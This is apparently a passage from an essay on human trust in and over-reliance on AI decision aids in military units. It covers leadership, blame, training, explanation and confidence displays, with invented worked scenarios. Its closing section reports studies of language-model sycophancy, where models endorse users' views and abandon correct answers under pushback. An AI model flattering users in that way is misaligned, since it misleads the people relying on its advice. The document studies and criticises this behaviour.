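Distrust also spreads between teammates. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams about how trust and distrust pass between members. Interviews show how people explain a change of mind, but they don't measure its size. In another study by Duan and colleagues, on trust and distrust passing from one team to another, participants' trust in the person spreading the opinion reflected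 favouritism towards their own group. A platoon might therefore dismiss another platoon's warning that the tablets fail in dust, even if it is as reliable as a warning from its own members.

In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 participants played a resource allocation game with an AI and a teammate who was secretly working for the researchers and had trained to express high, neutral or low trust. The researchers examined whether this affected participants' choice of words, which is very different from a decision to fire. But an army could run a similar experiment by scripting a sergeant's remarks about an AI decision aid, then measuring over-reliance and under-reliance among the soldiers who heard them.

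*TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams with several people and robots, combines a person's direct experience of a robot with indirect experience through teammates. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters when a leader speaks. Suppose an aid is right half the time in dust, but a sergeant says it is right nine times in ten, and a soldier gives his word the same weight as ten of her own contacts. Applying Laplace's rule to both kinds of experience together gives these estimates.

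| Soldier's own contacts in dust | Estimate without the sergeant | Estimate with the sergeant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 83% |
| 10, of which 5 right | 50% | 68% |
| 40, of which 20 right | 50% | 58% |

The sergeant's opinion has the most effect on the soldier who has just arrived, and it still has some effect after 40 contacts. Repetition can make a unit very sure of an aid based on one man's impression. If two corporals repeat the sergeant's opinion and the soldier counts all three opinions as separate evidence, her estimate after ten contacts is 79 per cent instead of 68.

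### Introducing the aid and checking it in public

Experiments suggest that the way an aid is introduced affects how much people rely on it. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily when a line of text described it as well tested, and a company commander who has used the aid may well have more influence than that. The warning that the Australian trainees heard may have made them rely on their aid less. Praise or warning alone gives soldiers no reason to treat one label differently from another. A leader can give them a reason by saying where the aid works and where it doesn't, though no experiment described so far has tested that kind of introduction on a unit.

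Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that leaders should model "disciplined questioning" of AI in front of subordinates. His advice is professional opinion based on Army leadership doctrine, which already requires leaders to think critically, communicate and prepare for the failure of any single system.

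Hay's main evidence comes from NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often, and they talked less with each other before deciding. If a tablet has the same effect in a platoon, soldiers will lose some of the conversation in which they would have caught its mistakes. A leader might restore that conversation by questioning the tablet's label aloud, but Hay does not describe any crew whose captain did this, so the experiments cannot show that it works.

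Voicing doubt about an AI aid may also not be enough to limit its influence. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams worked with an AI assistant that was helpful in some conditions and unhelpful in others. People trusted the unhelpful assistant less, but it still drew the team's attention to whatever it mentioned and influenced the words they used, even though they regarded it as an outsider. If a battalion commander says he doesn't trust the planning aid but leaves its map on the big screen, his staff may spend the evening discussing the ford it shows, unless they wrote down their own options first.

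### Who may override the aid, and who takes the blame

The person who decides can always reject a decision aid's advice in principle, but in practice it depends on what she has to do first. If a platoon leader may call for fire on a red box by herself but has to radio her company commander before ignoring one, following the aid is easier, whatever the manual says about human judgement. Support for this effect comes from argument and accident reports, not experiments.

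The authority is also of little use without knowledge. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, describes taking part in the first live flight of new autonomy software for the service's uncrewed combat aircraft. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, he commanded it to a heading the team had planned in advance, and an expert on the software was on call throughout. A lieutenant with a tablet has no such planned response or expert to call. Search argues that guidance must set out how far operators are responsible for what a system does, or they will have no reason to trust it or answer for it.

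Hay suspects that the risk of punishment encourages commanders to follow the AI. A commander who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look negligent or reckless, but one who followed the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. This too is opinion, although Hay cites a study in which people who relied heavily on AI spent less time evaluating its explanations.

A little arithmetic shows how strong such an incentive could be. Let *q* be the chance that the aid is wrong when a soldier disagrees with it. If she cares only about blame, she will override it when

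*q* > B(override) / (B(override) + B(follow))

where B(override) is the blame for wrongly overriding the aid and B(follow) is the blame for wrongly following it. If the two are equal, she overrides whenever the aid is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings four times the blame, she needs to be 80 per cent sure. In the invented record of 100 contacts, the aid was wrong in eight of the 11 cases in dust where the platoon leader disagreed with it, or 73 per cent. Self-interest would make her follow it every time and get eight vehicles wrong instead of three.

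A commander can overcorrect by blaming soldiers too heavily for wrongly following the aid. In clear weather the aid was wrong in only two of 16 disagreements. If a soldier were blamed more than seven times as much for wrongly following it as for wrongly rejecting it, she would minimize blame by rejecting it in all 16, and she would be wrong in 14. Punishing by results is also unfair, because even Sergeant Reyes, who used the best rule available to him, was wrong in five disagreements. A fairer commander would consider what he could see at the time and whether he had time to look again.

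Leaders may also reprimand someone who was right to reject a machine's warning. Huitt (2025), in *Leadership*, recalls the Soviet officer who refused to believe a false warning of an American missile attack. The officer in that 1983 incident, Stanislav Petrov, later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log. He worked in strategic warning, not in a tactical unit, but any sergeant would understand what his colleagues could have learned from the reprimand: rejecting a warning can get them into trouble even when they are right.

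### The time allowed and the talk afterwards

Ordering a unit to check an AI aid's labels has little effect if the pace of operations leaves no time for it. Suppose an aid labels 12 vehicles an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every label would take the whole hour, so if a commander orders his platoons to check them all and keep moving, they can't do both. The platoons will skip some checks, and whoever is holding the tablet will probably decide which ones.

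Search proposes treating the operator's attention as part of the risk. He says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. By the same reasoning, an aid that is safe enough for a platoon halted behind a wall may not be safe enough once the platoon is moving. Hay expects tired soldiers to make more errors with AI and wants the Army to test this by varying stress, fatigue and tempo at its combat training centres. So far, the support for giving soldiers more time consists of opinion and disputed accounts, such as those of the officers who used Lavender.

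After an exercise, a unit holds an after-action review to discuss what happened and why. In a relevant 2019 field study, which did not involve AI, Tatiana Toumbeva and colleagues followed recruits through US Army basic training. The recruits rated one another on the researchers' scales, which described specific behaviour for each of the Army's values, such as "may fail to listen to others" under respect. The recruits tended to improve with feedback and discussion, and their ratings were also related to how much they trusted each other.

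Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues, including Toumbeva, argue in *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* (2023) that units could build trust in AI the same way, by observing what people and machines do instead of guessing at attitudes. This is a theory, and nobody has shown that the method transfers, but it would make discussion more useful. A platoon can do much more with the observation that Sergeant Cole accepted nine labels in dust without looking up than with the opinion that he trusts the tablet too much.

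The commander's omissions from the review also matter. If the platoon discusses only the labels that turned out wrong, soldiers will get a one-sided picture of the aid's record. If they discuss only how quickly they fired, they will learn to see checking as a delay. The review is also a commander's best chance to praise a soldier for checking a label that turned out to be right, because that check otherwise looks like wasted time.

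### Contradicting the aid and the captain

If a captain says on the radio that a red box on the tablet looks right, a private who doubts it has to contradict her to say so. If he stays silent, she may take his silence as confirmation. A captain is therefore less likely to hear about the aid's faults the more she likes it.

Whether people speak up depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can question a senior or admit a mistake without humiliation or punishment. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson of Harvard linked it to behaviour such as asking for help and discussing errors. Rank makes psychological safety harder to achieve. In a 2012 survey by Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote, crew members at a European airline reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought safety called for it, even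 though airlines had spent decades training crews to do so.

In 1991 James Driskell and Eduardo Salas reported an experiment in which US Navy trainees made decisions with a partner of higher or lower status. Under stress, both senior and junior partners became more receptive to each other's views. This suggests that captains might listen more under pressure than people expect, but privates may also give up a correct judgement more readily just when it would help the captain. The stress was mild compared with combat, and no AI aid supported the senior partner.

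Huitt, an Army lieutenant colonel, says leaders have to work at learning to disagree with superiors and admit error. Armies have also long known a simpler remedy for deference, which is to hear from junior people first. The US Articles of War of 1806 required members of a court-martial to vote in order, starting with the most recently commissioned. A captain using an AI tablet can do the same by asking a private what he sees before she shows him the AI's label or gives her own view. This takes a few seconds and keeps the label and her opinion from influencing his first impression.

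Another remedy is to assign someone to dissent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend "cognitive red-teaming", in which officers routinely practise contesting a judgement. An assigned critic does not need the courage to start an argument. However, in experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person playing devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than one who really disagreed. A commander who appoints a critic therefore still needs to notice when a lieutenant looks unhappy.

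### What officers and services are proposing

In September 2026, much of the debate about AI in the US Air Force focused on uncrewed aircraft and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little direction. Both do more than a decision aid, but they raise similar questions about leadership. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is an odd goal, since an airman can be comfortable with an untrustworthy system.

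Search makes the most specific proposal on doctrine, an "agent manual" that applies across types of aircraft and helps operators judge whether surprising behaviour is clever or a malfunction. It would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a pilot. Simulators would supply a "heatmap" showing how reliable the agent is at each task. For the platoon leader's tablet, the equivalent would be a card giving separate figures for clear weather and dust. Search warns that such figures can be unreliable if live sensor data is worse than the training data, or if a software update introduces a bug. He also opposes senior leaders simply ordering units to use these systems in a particular way, because he thinks the people who use them in combat should decide what is valuable.

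Training plans are less specific. In April 2026, the Air Force endorsed a strategy to bring all its personnel to a baseline of AI literacy, but it had given no start date, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026). In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said simulations and exercises would be key to operators' trust in uncrewed wingmen.

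Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and take responsibility for every risk the agents take. His experience comes partly from commanding airmen and partly from a hobby project in which agents search for cheap computer hardware. He makes a good case for qualifying agents task by task. In published tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A captain who had watched only the robotics task would have misjudged how reliable the model was on other tasks.

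The word "subordinate" is harder to defend. Nichols himself says that a person who takes up a post becomes answerable for it and an AI agent does not, so he wants the commander to answer for everything. Pfaff starts from a similar premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, that armies should not treat a model as a staff officer. The Pentagon may soon have to choose its own wording, because a June 2026 national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of its directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command", as Nichols notes in War on the Rocks. That requirement would not settle when a sergeant may ignore a system.

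Two articles from the autumn of 2026 focus on command judgement. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for clear procedures on how people may use AI in decisions, human verification of lethal actions, after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Including successes in the reports is sensible. But the boards could discourage careful lieutenants from using the AI at all if they investigate a platoon for acting on a wrong label but not for ignoring a correct one.

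Brittain-Hale and Soldaat regard automation bias as "habituated compliance" that builds up over many decisions. They want red-teaming, written reasoning from commanders that others can audit, command records that log possible bias, and a way to work without the machine. Their proposals are aimed at strategic command and military academies. A battalion staff could also write a short account of why it chose a particular ford, but a platoon leader who can't write under fire could give her reason in one sentence on the radio for somebody else to record.

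They also cite research in which people accepted between 60 and 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when they were demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets switched to wrong advice in only about 8 per cent of cases. The two figures come from different tasks and may not measure the same thing, but a commander who believed the higher one might urge caution on soldiers who already ignore the aid too often.

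### The cost of caution

In July 2026, Kendall said "Let the AI do it" in remarks that set machines against human operators (Stassis, 2026). Those who share his impatience think that cautious leaders waste useful systems. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool "saved a lot of aircraft" during the campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026). If he is right, a squadron might have lost some of those aircraft if its commander had discouraged using the tool.

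Defence against drones makes the case more urgent. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, told a conference panel that trust in a system is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wants people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt's company sells such systems, and under his plan they would eventually stop being decision aids. But he is right that a habit of checking everything can get people killed when a swarm is half a minute away.

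Search thinks that operators without guidance will fall back on intuition under stress and "throw out anything they don't understand". In that case the Air Force will have paid for autonomous aircraft that it uses as ordinary drones. The Australian trainees ignored the labels even where their own visual judgment was wrong, which suggests that he may be right about decision aids too.

Banning an aid can do more harm than ordering soldiers to obey it. In the record of 100 invented contacts, always following the aid gave more right answers than never following it, although a captain who mainly feared shelling harmless vehicles might still prefer the ban. Following the aid only in clear weather did best. Leaders who want that result have to teach soldiers when to follow the aid and when not to, which takes more effort than encouraging them to always trust or always distrust it.

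Commanders are also likely to see more reasons for caution than for use, because too little trust seldom leads to an inquiry.

### An illustration: one captain, two introductions

The following scene is invented. Captain Lind commands an infantry company of about 120 soldiers, which has just received tablets that mark hostile vehicles in drone video. She has two weeks before an exercise.

A leader can discourage soldiers from checking an AI aid without ever telling them to stop. Suppose a company commander introduces an AI tablet as the newest member of the company. She says that the Army has tested it and that it is right 95 times in 100, which is true in clear weather. On the first day of practice, a red box appears on the screen, and she says "There he is" and calls for mortars. Later, in dust, Sergeant Ruiz wrongly decides that a vehicle the tablet has marked is harmless, and she asks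 him in front of his platoon what made him think he knew better. At the review, she shows one slide, on which the time from red box to fire mission has fallen from four minutes to 90 seconds.

During the exercise, the wind picks up and a box appears around a lorry. Private Hale, watching through binoculars, thinks he sees a water tank on the back. The captain says over the radio that it looks good to her. Hale mentions the tank to Ruiz, who remembers the slide and says the captain has the same picture they have. The umpire rules that the company has destroyed its own battalion's water supply.

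Now suppose she introduces the same tablet differently. She tells the company that engineers tested it on armoured vehicles in open country and clear weather, and that nobody has measured how well it works in dust. She puts a drone picture on the wall with the label covered and asks Hale, the most junior soldier there, what he sees. She then gives her own wrong answer and uncovers the label, which is correct. Anyone may say "check" on the radio, and the company will then take two minutes to look again unless it is under fire. When Ruiz makes his mistake in dust, she asks him what he could see and says she would probably have made the same call. A corporal keeps a whiteboard tally of what the soldier thought, what the tablet showed and what the vehicle was.

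The wind gets up, the lorry appears, and Hale says "check". Two minutes later they have all seen the water tank.

The next afternoon the air is clear, and Hale says "check" again, this time about an armoured car. The tablet is right, but while the company takes a second look, the car moves behind a ridge. Ten minutes later the umpire rules that it has destroyed second platoon's lead vehicle. At the review, Ruiz blames the two-minute rule for the four simulated deaths. Captain Lind looks at the tally on the whiteboard. The tablet has been right about 19 of 20 vehicles in clear weather and four of nine in dust. She keeps the rule for dust. In clear weather, the platoon under threat will now take cover and warn the others as soon as a box appears, then check from cover before anyone fires.

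## Which training and design measures improve reliance?

Captain Lind's two-minute check saved a water lorry but later led to the loss of second platoon's lead vehicle. Most measures that make people question an AI aid carry the same risk, because people who check more may also reject more correct advice. A test of whether people catch an AI's errors must therefore also test whether they leave its correct output unchanged, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out.

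In the invented record of 100 contacts, the platoon leader and her aid disagree about 27 vehicles, and the aid is right about 17 of them. Suppose she starts by following every label. An instructor could warn her only that the aid makes mistakes, and she would then reject about half the labels she disagrees with. Or he could tell her that the aid does badly in dust, and she would then ignore it there.

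| | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected | Vehicles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 of 10 | 0 of 17 | 86 |
| General warning | 5 of 10 | 9 of 17 | 82 |
| Warning about dust | 2 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 91 |

If a study counted only how often she followed wrong labels, the general warning would look like a success, even though she gets fewer answers right than before.

### Coordination training and trust training

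*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of training on 30 three-person crews operating a simulated drone. In each crew, one participant planned the route and another photographed targets. Both believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. The 60 participants came from Arizona State University and the surrounding area.

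After training, each crew flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each of the last four. Sometimes the equipment failed, and the photographer lost the flight data or could no longer send messages to the pilot. At other times the pilot misunderstood messages, set the wrong height and speed, or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

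Ten crews received only basic training. Ten received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example during one practice mission by offering or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60. It returned to the 60-second timing for the real missions. The remaining ten received trust-calibration training. They saw slides that described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, with instructions to persist with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the crews to resend their message.

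| Compared with basic training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Information offered before anyone asked | More | No detectable change |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No detectable change | Higher |
| Speed and success in photographing targets | Better | No detectable change |
| Recovery from the pilot's errors | Better | No detectable change |
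| Recovery from equipment failures | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Only the crews with coordination training recovered from the pilot's errors more often than the basic group, even though they ended up trusting the pilot less than crews with calibration training did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust made little difference because nobody else could fly the aircraft, so crews had to work through the pilot's errors however much they trusted it. A platoon leader who doubts her tablet can use binoculars instead, so a better sense of when to trust it might help her more.

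It isn't clear that the second kind of training calibrated trust. The crews' agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" held steady while the pilot repeatedly failed, but the groups did not differ on a longer questionnaire, and the experiment compared neither set of answers with the pilot's actual reliability. It also didn't count how often crews followed or rejected advice. The coordination result is more convincing because it is based on what people did. It is also the opposite of the result in the earlier drone experiments, where crews picked up bad habits from software that never volunteered information. But the training did not help when equipment failed and crews had to reroute messages through a different person, which they had never practised.

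### Practice with planted errors

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

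In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent also missed the fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. By then, the students who had only heard the warning had experienced a missed alarm themselves. Planted errors seem to give people that experience safely in a classroom. With about a dozen students in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the first gap was large.

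The practice did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of them accepted it, with almost equal numbers in each group. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the opposite pattern. Students who practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look harder for trouble when the aid was silent. An instructor with a tablet would therefore have to include both false red boxes and hostile vehicles with no box.

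Checking is not always enough. A fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so an order to check would not have helped them. They presumably either didn't understand what they saw or gave it less weight than the aid's answer.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also found that people's experience of an aid's failures had strong effects. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The two findings are compatible, since planted errors can make a mistake less common without preventing it entirely.

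An article in Small Wars Journal, by people who work with Athena, an AI grading assistant that soldiers developed, proposes a different kind of practice. Military teachers would question Athena's grades hundreds of times before anyone asks a commander to question a targeting recommendation under fire. This practice would be safe and take few resources. Its benefit is doubtful, because the students in Bahner's experiment did not carry caution from one function of an aid to another function of the same aid, and grading essays has much less in common with choosing artillery targets than those two functions had with each other.

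### Skills to keep without the aid

A soldier who can't identify a vehicle unaided can't tell when an AI's label is wrong. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, argues that commanders should draw a "competence line" through their unit's work. This means deciding which tasks to give to machines, which to share, and which skills soldiers must keep without any machine, then training and testing people accordingly. Reid worries that because AI agents can now do large parts of a staff's work, officers may approve products whose assumptions they don't understand.

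Soldiers need these skills both when the aid stops working and when it works but is wrong. The US Army has already begun to prepare for loss of equipment by putting new emphasis on maps and compasses, because satellite navigation and radio may not be available in a future war (Sampson, 2026, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*). The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes how M16 rifles jammed in firefights after soldiers received them with little training and no cleaning kits.

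Wrong output is harder to prepare for, because nothing visibly breaks. Stenson's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* describes an AI tool that used an outdated manual to write a question for a test on Army doctrine. The person preparing the test noticed only because they were an expert on the subject. The Army's policy there is to have people review every line a language model writes, but this is a safeguard only if the reviewers know the doctrine well enough to catch the model's errors.

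Soldiers may lose a skill if they leave the work to the model during practice. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a Wharton study in which students who used generative AI did better during practice, then scored 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. The problem didn't show until the exam, and it could go unnoticed in the same way in a platoon that always trains with its tablets on.

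Regular identification tests with the labels covered would reveal such a decline and give each soldier a record of her own accuracy, which few units now keep. The tests would take time from other work, though, and a competence line is useful partly because it allows commanders to let some skills lapse.

### Confidence figures and stated limits

If the tablet displayed "95%" beside a red box in clear weather and "50%" in dust, the platoon leader could trust it more in clear weather than in dust without having to discover the difference herself. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying the AI's confidence for each task improved the match between people's trust and the AI's performance but did not make people's decisions more accurate.

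The invented record suggests one way that result can happen. A low confidence figure in dust helps the platoon leader only because she correctly identifies 75 per cent of dusty vehicles by herself. If she were right only half the time, like the aid, an accurate figure would improve her trust but leave her score at 86. To improve a user's score, a confidence display needs accurate figures and a user who can do better than the aid when the figure is low.

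A written statement of limits can provide some of the same benefit without any calculation by the software. It has to be specific, as Captain Lind's second introduction was, because a general warning may have too little effect or too much. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue that training should cover people's limits as well as the machine's. They point out that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. A platoon told that its tablet now has a reliable warning for dust might likewise move through dust less carefully. They also propose introducing AI gradually and monitoring operators along with the software. These proposals are the opinions of two serving officers and a researcher.

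### Reasons for the advice

An explanation might be a phrase such as "long barrel, tracked wheels", or shading on the part of the image that most affected the label. Designers hope that users who see a bad reason will reject the advice. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong. With explanations, the people and the AI together did no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

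Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Shading over a suspected gun barrel meets that condition because the platoon leader can see at a glance whether it is a barrel or a drainpipe. Checking a paragraph on why the enemy commander will probably withdraw takes about as much work as writing it, so that kind of explanation does not meet the condition.

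The US Army and DARPA funded *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a study of explanations in medical emergencies. Its 263 participants were civilians with no medical training, most of them recruited through Reddit. They read about emergencies and chose which casualty to treat, then saw what an AI decision-maker had chosen in a similar case and rated how much they trusted it. Some participants saw the AI's reasons, some could reveal them with a button, and some got none.

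People trusted the AI more when it had made the same choice as they had. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 1.87 times those of people who had chosen differently. In Smith and colleagues' statistical model, showing an explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 among people who disagreed with the AI and by only 1.1 among those who agreed, though none of the reported tests of explanations was statistically significant. Smith and colleagues conclude the opposite, that explanations worked mainly on people who already agreed with the AI, reinforcing trust instead of creating it. This is plausible, but their model does not support it.

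The study could not have shown whether explanations improved reliance, because DARPA's programme deals with dilemmas that have no right answer. The programme also aims at AI that would make such decisions by itself, which goes beyond a decision aid. If the researchers' conclusion holds up in other data, it will be a reason for caution, because explanations would mostly make soldiers surer of advice they were going to follow anyway.

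### Judging before seeing the advice

Software can hide an AI's label until the user has entered her own answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that such functions have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations. But three of them failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations in a study where 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. They were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

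*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that the benefits of cognitive forcing functions often come at the expense of usability and satisfaction. But users' preferences are a poor guide to which ones reduce over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people who were writing with help from AI-generated plans. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance without adding to mental effort, yet participants found a different prompt, which posed "what if" questions, more helpful.

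The assumptions prompt would suit a battalion staff. Before the major accepts the ford, the aid could list the plan's assumptions, such as that the river has not risen since Tuesday. An officer can check an assumption like that more directly than she can check the whole plan. For a platoon leader, judging first means saying "lorry" or "tank" before the box appears, which takes seconds. This doesn't help her find vehicles the aid never marks, unless she has to search the whole picture before any labels appear.

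Designers can also make overruling the aid as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. On a tablet, for example, a user might accept a label with one tap but have to open a menu and type a reason to reject it.

### A running indicator of when to trust the aid

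Henrique and Santos propose a second piece of software that learns when to rely on the aid and when to rely on the user. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which option works best under conditions it can observe before choosing.

For the tablet, the choices would be "hostile" and "not hostile". Before each decision, the algorithm receives the conditions, the aid's label and the soldier's judgement. It estimates which answer will earn the most points, then marks any opinion that matches it as one to trust. Once somebody finds out what the vehicle was, the algorithm receives its points and adjusts its estimates. It rates each opinion separately, so it could favour the soldier's in dust and the aid's an hour later in clear weather.

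One version scores each answer *a* with the formula

score(*a*) = θₐᵀ*x* + √(*x*ᵀ*A*ₐ⁻¹*x*)

Here *x* is a list of numbers describing the situation and the opinions, and θₐ holds the weights that the algorithm has learned for answer *a*. Their product is the expected points. The matrix *A*ₐ records the situations in which the algorithm has tried that answer, and the square root is a bonus that is large when few of them were similar to the current one. The algorithm chooses the answer with the highest score.

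The bonus makes the algorithm try answers it has little data on, so that it can collect more. Suppose that, in dust, it expects 0.60 points from "not hostile" and 0.45 from "hostile", with bonuses of 0.10 and 0.30. The totals are 0.70 and 0.75, so it recommends trusting whoever thinks the vehicle is hostile, mainly because it has little data on that answer. This is a sensible way to learn which advertisements people click on, but it would be dangerous when soldiers are deciding whether to call for artillery. Engineers would need to remove the bonus after training, before soldiers used the indicator in combat.

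Henrique and Santos tested three versions of the indicator by replaying decisions from earlier experiments. In one set of data, 21 doctors judged videos of bowel growths before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. With scores converted from points to percentages, the doctors were right 80 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The best version of the indicator reached 96 per cent and the worst 75 per cent, which was below the doctors working alone. A different version was best in each of the three sets of data, so an army would have to test them on its own task before choosing.

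The 96 per cent figure is probably too high for a platoon. The 8,619 recorded decisions covered only 504 videos, an average of about 17 per video, so the algorithm may partly have learned the answers to particular videos instead of when to trust whom. A platoon leader rarely sees the same vehicle in the same light that often. The method also depends on someone learning the right answer promptly after each decision, which soldiers often don't.

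Nobody made a decision with the indicator in view, so the test cannot show how people would respond to it. They might rely on it too little or too much, ignoring it or following it without thinking, just as they can with the decision aid itself.

### How a language model should answer

A staff officer can ask a language model follow-up questions and argue with it, so how it responds affects how well she can judge its advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research finding that fluent help gives people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. A major who has read a polished plan for crossing the ford may therefore feel ready to defend it before she understands it.

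Another problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiments dealt with personal conflicts, not military plans, but an army that chose its planning aid based on officers' preferences might end up with the one that corrected them least.

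In a more recent experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model became more accurate, on average, at questions with a right answer. They also became more confident. Their choices became more alike, but less so when the model was made more sycophantic. An agreeable model can therefore still be useful, though the average gain doesn't show how the model responds to an officer who starts out confident and wrong.

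This evidence suggests that a planning aid should state uncertainty about particular facts, for instance by reporting that the ford was 80 centimetres deep on Tuesday and that nobody has measured it since. A general confidence score would be less useful because, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models could not yet estimate their own uncertainty reliably.

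The aid should also show the source of each important claim, with the date and a link to the passage. If the edition number had been visible, even a non-expert might have caught the test question taken from an old manual. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that clickable sources affect how much people trust an AI, so links could reassure a tired captain who never opens them. The unit therefore has to assign someone to open them.

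If the commander asks for a frontal attack across open ground, the aid should state the main objection before it writes the plan. It should keep a correct answer when an officer only repeats her disagreement, and change it when she supplies new information. Models have often failed at this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. Newer models may do better, and a staff can test theirs by asking the same question in two separate sessions, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached.

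When the aid has made an error, it should identify the wrong figure and every part of the plan that depends on it. An apology alone does not help the officer repair the plan, and apologizing to an officer who is herself mistaken makes matters worse.

Sycophancy also complicates the advice to judge first. According to the same paper, a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong belief 64 per cent of the time on average. Unlike a classifier's label, which doesn't depend on what the platoon leader has said about the vehicle, a language model's answer may depend on what the major has typed. Before she asks, she should write her own view of the crossing on paper, where the model can't read it.

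### Time, attention and too much doubt

Most of these measures require attention that soldiers may not have. The students who had practised with missed alarms looked up information about 19 times a minute while nothing was wrong, compared with 14 for the others. They could spare that attention in a laboratory, but a soldier who spends longer on the screen has less time to watch the road. Research on whether time pressure increases automation bias has produced conflicting results, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. It is therefore unclear whether hurried people need such measures most.

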